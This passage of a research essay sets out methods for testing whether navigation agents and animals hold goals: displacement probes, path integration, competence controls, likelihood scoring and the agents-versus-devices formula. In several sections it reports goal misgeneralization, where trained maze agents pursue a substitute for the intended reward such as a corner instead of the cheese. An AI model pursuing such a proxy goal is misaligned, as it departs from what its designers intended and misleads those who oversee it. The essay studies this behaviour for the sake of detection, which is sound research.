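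### Whether the new view contradicts the memory

These agents saw a full panorama at every step, so the new view often contradicted what they remembered. On the tiled floor, an experimenter can control this conflict. If the tiles around the new position are plain grey, as they should also be in some training runs, the agent can rely only on its memory. With coloured tiles, the test measures whether the agent follows the tiles or its memory when the two disagree. Running both versions distinguishes an agent that has no running sum from one that has a sum but follows the tiles instead.

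Some designers want an agent's current surroundings to override its memory. In *NavHarness* (2026), a robot that is moved to a new place between tasks keeps its stored memories and receives views of its surroundings to identify where it is. The system is meant to correct its path after such a move, so a shifted endpoint would be a fault.

### Telling a wrong goal from confusion

A displaced agent that fails to reach either endpoint may simply be confused. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide useful categories for this. They trained small recurrent agents in a simulated square pool with a hidden platform. In the version they studied most, the only landmark was a poster on the north wall. They sorted the agents' paths into five types:

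- swimming directly to the platform
- taking a less certain but still fairly direct path
- testing corners
- circling
- getting stuck

The same agent behaved differently from one episode to the next, so a single displaced run would be weak evidence. If the agent circles and gets stuck more often after displacement than after a pause without a move, it is probably confused. A program that Liu and Borisyuk trained to sort the paths was about 80% accurate overall and over 90% accurate at separating the first three types from the last two. An agent that tests a corner and happens to find the platform there also looks like one that swam directly.

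Their agents started each episode at a random place, facing a random direction, so they could not locate the platform from a running sum of their movements until they had seen the poster. In a displacement test, the experimenter should therefore move the agent after it has seen the poster and turned away.

Wiping a displaced agent's memory can itself change how the agent behaves. Conrad and colleagues found that resetting a drone's memory when the agent took back control made collisions more frequent, because the reset also removed useful information. A wiped agent is still a useful comparison. If an agent with its memory intact goes to the shifted endpoint and a wiped one wanders, memory was guiding the first agent.

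The agent's first movements after the change are the best evidence of what its memory held, because later movements also reflect new observations. When Conrad and colleagues gave the normal and interrupted drones identical observations, the difference between their internal states shrank. It shrank much less in real flights, where each drone's steering changed what it observed next.

### Agents that navigate without sight

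The best-known experiment on moving a memory from one agent to another predates these tests. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained LSTM agents to reach a given point in simulated houses without vision, touch or hearing. The agents succeeded 95.1% of the time in houses they had never entered. Their path efficiency, which compares their routes with the shortest ones and counts failures as zero, was 62.9%. A simple rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets had a path efficiency of 46%, even when the researchers supplied the direction to turn at each wall. Agents without memory almost never succeeded.

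After an agent had reached its target, the researchers put a second agent, trained separately to use such memories, at the start and gave it the first agent's final memory. Its path efficiency was 85%, and it cut out the first agent's loops and detours. It did equally well going from the target back to the start. The memory was therefore not just a list of moves to replay.

The memory itself accounts for only about 13 points of the rise from 62.9% to 85%. Second agents that received an empty memory, or one from an untrained network led along the same path, scored about that much lower than those with the real one. The other nine points or so must have come from something else, perhaps the second agent's own training.

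These agents are poor subjects for the ant test. At every step they received the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, all measured from the start, so the network did not have to add up its own movements. If an experimenter moved the agent and the position reading changed to match, the agent should correct its path. If the reading ignored the move, the agent should head for a point shifted from the goal by the same amount. Either result would follow from the reading, whatever the memory held. A proper test would need an agent that receives only its latest movement and has to track its position itself.

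Training in many houses was also essential. Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house, with fixed coordinates, and it memorised the shortest paths there. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one.

### Networks that learn to keep the sum

In 2018, Banino and colleagues trained a recurrent network to do path integration, which means predicting its location from the speed and direction of its movement. Some of its units became active in a regular grid of places, like the grid cells in mammals' brains. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, these units helped an agent navigate difficult environments and take short cuts as mammals do. Because the network holds its location estimate internally, an experimenter could move such an agent without passing the movement on to the network. If the agent steers by that estimate, it should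 miss its goal by the size of the displacement until something it sees corrects the estimate.

Later work cast doubt on the grid-like units as a sign of path integration. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) notes that Banino and colleagues obtained them only with dropout, a training method that switches off random units. It also describes a test of hundreds of networks trained to find paths, most of which developed no grid cells without particular settings. Looking for grid cells therefore can't replace displacing the agent as a test of path integration.

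More recent agents keep their memory when the simulator moves them during normal training. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a recurrent agent in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where it could see only a three-by-three area. Whenever the agent reached the goal, the program returned it to the start but left its internal state unchanged, so that it could find a shorter route on the next attempt. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) uses the same kind of reset.

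This return to the start happened after every success in training, and the agent could learn to expect it, so the return is not a probe trial. Moving the agent to another square halfway along its route would be a real test.

Jin and Jia also replaced parts of the internal state. Their agent normally took about 250 steps to settle on a good route, but took about 50 when given the state from its best run in the same maze. The gain disappeared when they randomised the parts of that state that matched the agent's path most closely, and remained when they randomised the other parts instead. The parts that matched the path clearly guide the agent, but they could encode either the goal's location or a sequence of moves, because the start, the goal and the maze were all the same. Giving the agent the same state at a different starting square would show which they encode.

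In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), transformer agents search for a hidden reward on a five-by-five grid modelled loosely on the Morris water task. A transformer has direct access to its earlier observations, so an experimenter displacing one would keep or exchange its record of observations instead of a recurrent state.

### Reversing the direction an agent follows

An experimenter can also change the agent's heading directly. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies that receive the direction and distance to the goal as inputs. The direction comes from a learned space in which positions are arranged partly by how hard it is to get from one to another, so unlike a compass bearing, it can reflect a wall in the way.

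The researchers tested three policies that steered a simulated robot through a U-shaped maze, using 42 start-goal pairs with four initial headings each. With the correct direction, the robot reached the goal in 45.8% of cases. When they reversed only the direction, it succeeded in 0.2%, which would be one case in 504. Success also fell substantially when they supplied the direction to a different goal, a direction at right angles to the correct one, or no direction.

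This is strong evidence that the policies use the direction to the goal, but they do not store it. The program recalculates it from the robot's true position before every action, so a robot that has been moved should still go to the true goal. To imitate an ant, the experimenter would have to calculate the direction and distance from where the robot would have been if nobody had moved it. The robot should then head for a point shifted from the true goal by the displacement.

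A fall in success does not show where the robot went, and reversing the direction might have disrupted its behavior in general. A second experiment makes general disruption less likely. When a robot had to push a puck to a target, reversing the direction reduced success from 35.9% to 2.9%, but the robot still touched the puck frequently. Using the direction to a different goal would be a more informative test if the experimenter also counted how often the robot reached that goal.

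## Scoring the tests and reading each outcome

The table shows what each explanation predicts for five kinds of probe. These predictions apply when the subject has learned one route to one goal, a landmark stays at the goal, and the open route in the detour begins in the wrong direction. In the extended-space probe, the path continues beyond the trained goal, as it did behind the passable wall in CoinRun.

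| What controls the run | Start shift | Shifted apparatus | Displacement | Detour | Extended space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed movement | Same turn, wrong arm | Same turn | Same movement from the new spot | Runs to the block | Runs on, or stops at the practised distance |
| Direction strategy | Same compass direction | Same compass direction | Same direction, no fixed end | Stuck at the block | Runs past the old goal |
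| Landmark approach | To the landmark | To the landmark | To the landmark, if visible | Stuck, if the block is in the way | Stops at the landmark |
| Stored vector | Misses by the size of the shift | Misses by the size of the shift | Misses by the size of the displacement | Goes round and corrects its course | Stops at the old goal |
| Place goal | To the goal | To the goal's place in the room | To the goal, if it recognises the surroundings | Takes the open route | Stops at the old goal |
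| Mixture depending on context | Varies with the condition | Varies with the condition | Varies with the condition | Varies with the condition | Varies with the condition |
| *Usable without memory?* | Yes | Yes, by moving the maze within the picture | No, it is only another start shift | Yes, if the way round is in the picture | Yes |

An agent without memory cannot hold a stored vector either, so that row applies only to animals and to agents with memory.

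If a subject makes the same turn from a new start, and again after the experimenter moves the apparatus, it has learned a fixed movement. If it reaches the trained arm from the new start but takes the same compass direction after the experimenter slides the apparatus, it is probably using a direction strategy. If it misses the goal by exactly the distance the experimenter carried it, it has a stored vector, provided the same thing happens after outward trips in other directions.

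A subject that returns to the old place after both the start shift and the apparatus shift could have a place goal or could be approaching the landmark. None of the five probes separates these well, so the experimenter also has to move the landmark. If the subject instead searches at the same spot on the shifted apparatus, it may be locating the goal relative to the apparatus or moving in a fixed direction. A start shift within the apparatus will distinguish the two.

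Taking the open route in a detour test is evidence against both a fixed movement and a plain direction strategy, although simple rules such as following a wall can produce the same path. Running past the old goal rules out a goal at that spot, but the subject could still be heading for another place, such as the furthest point it can reach.

### Twenty probes and fourteen place choices

Real subjects make mistakes, so results are rarely as clean as those in the table. Suppose an experimenter gives 20 rats one start-shift probe each, and 14 go to the place. If a rat with a place goal enters the wrong arm 10% of the time, and a rat with a movement habit fails to repeat its turn 10% of the time, then the chance of a place choice is 0.9 for a rat with a place goal and 0.1 for a rat with a movement habit.

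The likelihood ratio compares how probable the result is under the two explanations:

(0.9¹⁴ × 0.1⁶) ÷ (0.1¹⁴ × 0.9⁶) = 9⁸, or about 43 million to 1 in favour of the place goal.

This seems decisive, but it only says that the place goal is much better than the movement habit. Neither explains the result well.

| Explanation | Chance of a place choice | Probability of 14 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Every rat has a place goal | 0.9 | 0.009 |
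| Every rat has a movement habit | 0.1 | 0.0000000002 |
| Every rat guesses | 0.5 | 0.037 |
| Three-quarters place goal, one-quarter habit | 0.7 | 0.192 |

The result is about 4 times as likely under guessing as under the place goal, because rats that err only 10% of the time should rarely make six errors in 20 probes. It is about 22 times as likely under the mixture as under the place goal, but that figure overstates the support for the mixture because its shares were chosen to fit the result. If every share from none to all had been equally likely beforehand, the result would be about 7 times as likely under the mixture as under the place goal, and only 1.6 times as likely as under guessing.

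The assumed error rate matters a lot. With errors of 20% instead of 10%, the place goal fits about three times as well as guessing, and a 70% chance of a place choice fits less than twice as well as the place goal. The experimenter should therefore estimate error rates from trials in which nothing has changed, rather than pick them after seeing the result.

A mixture is much easier to test if the experimenter says beforehand which conditions favour which behaviour. Suppose the experimenter predicts a place goal in 15 well-lit probes and a movement habit in 5 dim ones, and 14 of the 20 choices are place choices. If all 14 come from the well-lit probes, the results are 9⁵, or about 59,000, times as likely under this mixture as under a place goal in every probe. If 11 come from the well-lit probes and 3 from the dim ones, the results are about 37 times as likely under guessing as under the mixture.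 Experimenters can fix the cues in advance to test Restle's conclusion that the available cues decide what a rat learns.

### One network is one subject

The calculation treats the 20 choices as independent, which is reasonable for 20 rats with one probe each. If a single rat makes all 20 choices, the result describes only that rat, and its later choices may reflect what it learned on earlier unrewarded probes. A frozen policy does not learn from probes because its weights no longer change, so an experimenter can give every network the same thousands of probes in any order.

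Running one trained network thousands of times is like testing one rat thousands of times. It shows very precisely what that network does, but gives little evidence of what the same training would produce a second time.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting runs where the red line was in the way. They report that the behaviour in their experiments held across several random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights and the chance events in its training.

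In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) then trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this task and tested them on over 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents detected the object through one particular colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with the same procedure but a different seed could change an agent's preference, and some seeds produced agents that behaved quite unlike the rest.

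The number of networks also determines how precise a result is. Suppose an experimenter runs ten networks 1,000 times each, and seven always go to the place while three never do. Pooling the runs gives 70% with a misleadingly small standard error of less than half a percentage point. With the ten networks as the sample, the standard error is about 14 points. The pooled figure would also be 70% if each network went to the place on 70% of its runs, so the results for each network should appear separately.

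Small effects may be unstable even within one network. When Peli and Alex, two of the researchers who studied the maze agent, collected a second batch of 10,000 runs on the same network, one of the weaker influences on the agent's choice between cheese and corner no longer improved their predictions.

An exact copy of a network makes an excellent control, though it does not count as another subject. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out that a trained machine, unlike a person, can be copied, so an identical copy that missed some experience can show what that experience changed. For example, an experimenter who retrains a maze agent on scattered cheese can run the same probes on a copy from before the retraining.

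### Checking that the subject can still solve the maze

An agent that fails to reach the corner in an altered maze may lack either the goal or the skill. Schulz and Scheuber call what a machine can do when a situation calls for it an ability, and what it does when its abilities are intact a disposition. A goal is a disposition, so the experimenter has to check the ability first:

1. Build the altered maze and put the reward where it was in training, for example in the top-right corner.
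2. Run the agent many times and count how often it gets there.
3. Remove the reward or move it elsewhere, leave everything else alone, and run the agent again from the same start.

Suppose the agent reaches the corner in 90 of 100 runs with cheese there and in 30 of 100 without it. The 70 failures without cheese are evidence against a corner goal, because the agent can walk the route. If it reaches the corner in only 35 runs with cheese there and 30 without, it can hardly solve the maze, and its failures are weak evidence about its goal.

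Langosco and colleagues measured ability failures on training levels and goal failures on test levels. Their ability check would miss an agent that plays well on training levels but badly on altered ones, so the control should test ability in the altered maze.

The right standard is sometimes lower than a perfect score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated some test mazes that had no solution, so they took the score of agents trained only on mazes with the cheese away from the corner as the highest to expect.

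Difficulty also affects comparisons between mazes. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested made fewer optimal moves as grids grew larger and walls denser, even though its instructions always gave it the same goal. An experimenter comparing its behaviour in a small open grid and a large maze could mistake the drop for a weaker goal.

### Why spoiling the reward does not work on a frozen policy

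Outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes the food unappealing before the test, distinguishes habits from actions that depend on wanting the food. A frozen policy would fail this test whatever it had learned.

During training, the reward affects the network only through the rule that adjusts its weights, and it is not part of the picture the policy receives. If the designers change the value of the cheese from 10 to −10 after training, the policy still receives the same picture and assigns the same probability to each action. By the standard psychologists apply to rats, the agent has a habit, but the test could not have given any other result. CoinRun's critic estimates future reward but does not affect the agent's actions during a test.

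A rat can learn about the food outside the maze and bring that experience to its next run. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, explain that devaluation works because a goal can combine with new knowledge to change behaviour. A frozen policy without memory gets new knowledge only from the current picture. An experimenter can therefore test how it responds to a moved wall or moved cheese, but not to cheese that has lost its value and looks the same.

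An experimenter could make the test possible by training a different kind of agent. The cheese's colour could show its value, so that the agent learns to avoid the bad colour. Alternatively, an agent with memory that receives its most recent reward as an input could find out during an episode that the cheese has become worthless. Either result would apply only to the new agent. Retraining the original agent with a new reward would instead show how quickly its weights change.

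### The agent-versus-device formula

The comparison of goals ("agents") with fixed rules ("devices") in Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), who introduced it in *Agents and Devices*. A path's probability on each side is a weighted sum:

P(path, if agent) = sum over goals of (prior weight of the goal × probability of the path under that goal)

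P(path, if device) = sum over rules of (prior weight of the rule × probability of the path under that rule)

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule then gives:

P(agent, given the path) = P(path, if agent) ÷ [P(path, if agent) + P(path, if device)]

In Langosco and colleagues' check on constructed paths, the shortest routes to the goal's old position had natural-log probabilities of −14.1 under the goal hypotheses and −30 under the device hypotheses, which makes them about 8 million times as probable under the goal hypotheses.

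The choice of goals to include can reverse the result. Suppose a subject walks ten squares up a walled passage to an empty corner. If the corner is its goal, every move is the best one. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent makes a wrong move with some unknown probability and average over all values of that probability from 0 to 1, which gives ten correct moves a probability of 1/11.

Their devices choose each move based on the last move and the type of square ahead. After the first step, this subject makes the same move nine times in the same situation. Averaged over all possible rules for that situation, these nine moves have a probability of 1/220. The first move has a probability of 1/4, so the device probability for all ten moves is 1/880.

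- If the possible goals are the four corners of the maze, each has a weight of 1/4. The agent probability is about 1/44, and the agent explanation wins by 20 to 1.
- If the possible goals are all 400 squares of a larger maze, each has a weight of 1/400. The agent probability is about 1/4,400, and the device explanation wins by about 5 to 1.

The same path can give a different result if the observer chooses different weights. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's assumptions. The choice of weights usually matters less for longer paths with more turns.

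In their own tests, a subject that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device, as was one that turned whenever it met a wall. A subject that took 66 steps to reach a goal 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because the target was hard to reach by any simple rule.

An agent that changes goals partway along a path can look like a device. One subject headed for one coloured balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation was much more probable when the formula allowed only one goal per path, but the agent explanation was more probable when the goal could change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Langosco and colleagues did not allow for such changes, so their version could misclassify a maze agent whose goal depended on its location.

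The comparison also does not distinguish all the rows of the outcome table. A fixed turn and a simple direction strategy are both device rules. A subject that approaches a landmark on one square behaves the same as one whose goal is that square, so the formula counts both as agents.

### Whether behaviour can show a goal at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a measure of it shows only how well a particular model of the subject fits, and different models may fit equally well. The main difficulty they raise is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Adding a condition to a description always produces another goal that might fit the same behaviour.

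They also describe cases where a behavioural measure gives odd results. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse wandering at random does as well as one searching for cheese, because every path is equally good for finding it. The same happens if every path leads to the same outcome. These cases are a problem for a general formula, but less so for someone designing a probe, who can avoid mazes where the candidate goals would lead to the same moves.

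The argument about descriptions is harder to answer because an experimenter can test between any two descriptions that predict different behaviour, but the list of possible descriptions is endless. In practice, the experimenter can list a few candidates beforehand and claim only that the evidence favours one of them over the others.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) state the doubt mathematically in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume a competent AI system that chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best, and that this model is right about what each action does in training. They then ask what someone who observes the system's behaviour in training can infer about its choices elsewhere.

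In their example, the system chooses between two treatments, and an unrelated drug is about to set every patient's blood pressure to one level. In training, 40% of patients already had that level. The first treatment helped all of them and the second helped half. The observer has never seen the other 60% at that level. If the system believes that only the second treatment would help them, it will prefer the second by 0.4 (0.6 minus the first treatment's 0.2 advantage among the 40%). If it believes that only the first would help them, it will prefer the first by 0.8 (0.6 plus 0.2). Both beliefs fit the training data, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

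With these success rates, the observer could be sure that the system would choose the first treatment only if more than two-thirds of patients had already had that blood pressure. If the observer knows that something will change but not how, no amount of training behaviour rules out any choice.

The example assumes that the observer has correctly identified the system's goal. If the system has learned a substitute for the intended reward, as the maze agent did, the predictions become even less precise, and the observer can make none without some assumption about how the substitute relates to the intended reward. Bellot and colleagues also prove that prediction improves when a system's model is accurate in several environments, which is a reason to train and observe systems in varied settings.

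The proof's limit applies to predictions about environments where nobody has watched the system. A probe trial avoids the limit in one environment because researchers watch the subject there, but the limit still applies to environments they haven't tested. The proof also assumes a system that plans with a model of the world, so it has little bearing on a subject that follows a movement habit.

### Better tests and internal measurements

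Some researchers respond to the doubts by designing better experiments. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design the environments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal if the agent always behaves optimally and generalises perfectly. Trained networks do neither reliably. Even with such an agent, no experiment could detect whether every reward had been multiplied by the same positive number, because, as Langosco and colleagues note, this changes none of the agent's choices. This limit doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know where an agent will go.

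*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) calls on researchers to test AI agents as scientists test other behaving systems, by observing them, changing their surroundings and interpreting what they do. In its example from simulated walking robots, a simple controller that repeats a fixed rhythm without using sensors can match trained policies on standard benchmarks. When researchers add noise to the sensors, the trained policies get much worse, but the simple controller keeps working. Changing the conditions revealed a movement habit that could not be seen from the benchmark score.

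Cherep and colleagues also warn, based on animal research, that failing to detect an ability does not prove it is missing. The competence control is the same precaution applied to mazes.

In Brown and Young's maze experiments, each agent met all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The researchers separately recorded the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. They gave each object a single score, with the probability of choosing one object over another depending only on the difference between their scores. If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time, the second over the third 73% of the time, and the first over the third 88% of the time.

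The scores predicted the held-back pairs well, so the agents' preferences did not depend heavily on the particular pair. The doubt about descriptions remains, because a score for a red cross does not show whether the agent cares about its colour or its shape. Brown and Young compared scores across objects that shared features and found that shape usually mattered more.

Arghal and colleagues respond differently, by adding measurements from inside the network. They trained small programs, called probes (unrelated to probe trials), to read a language model's internal activity while the model crossed a grid. The probes recovered a rough map that included the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This helps separate ability from goal. If the map puts the goal one square too far left and the model goes to that square, the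 model is wrong about the location, but its miss is not a sign that it lacks the goal.

However, the prompt had stated the model's goal, so the researchers knew what to look for. With an agent trained by reward alone, they would first have to infer candidate goals from its behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of internal measurements too, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. Those programs did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the method of Arghal and colleagues, who read a network's activity while it acts. But it suggests that a probe fitted to one network may not work on another, so each newly trained network needs its own.

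Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that part of a goal may lie outside the subject. A mouse may find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese. Its internal activity would then show only a search for yellow. An experimenter could test whether the mouse is searching for yellow or for cheese by putting a yellow object that is not cheese in one arm and white cheese in the other.
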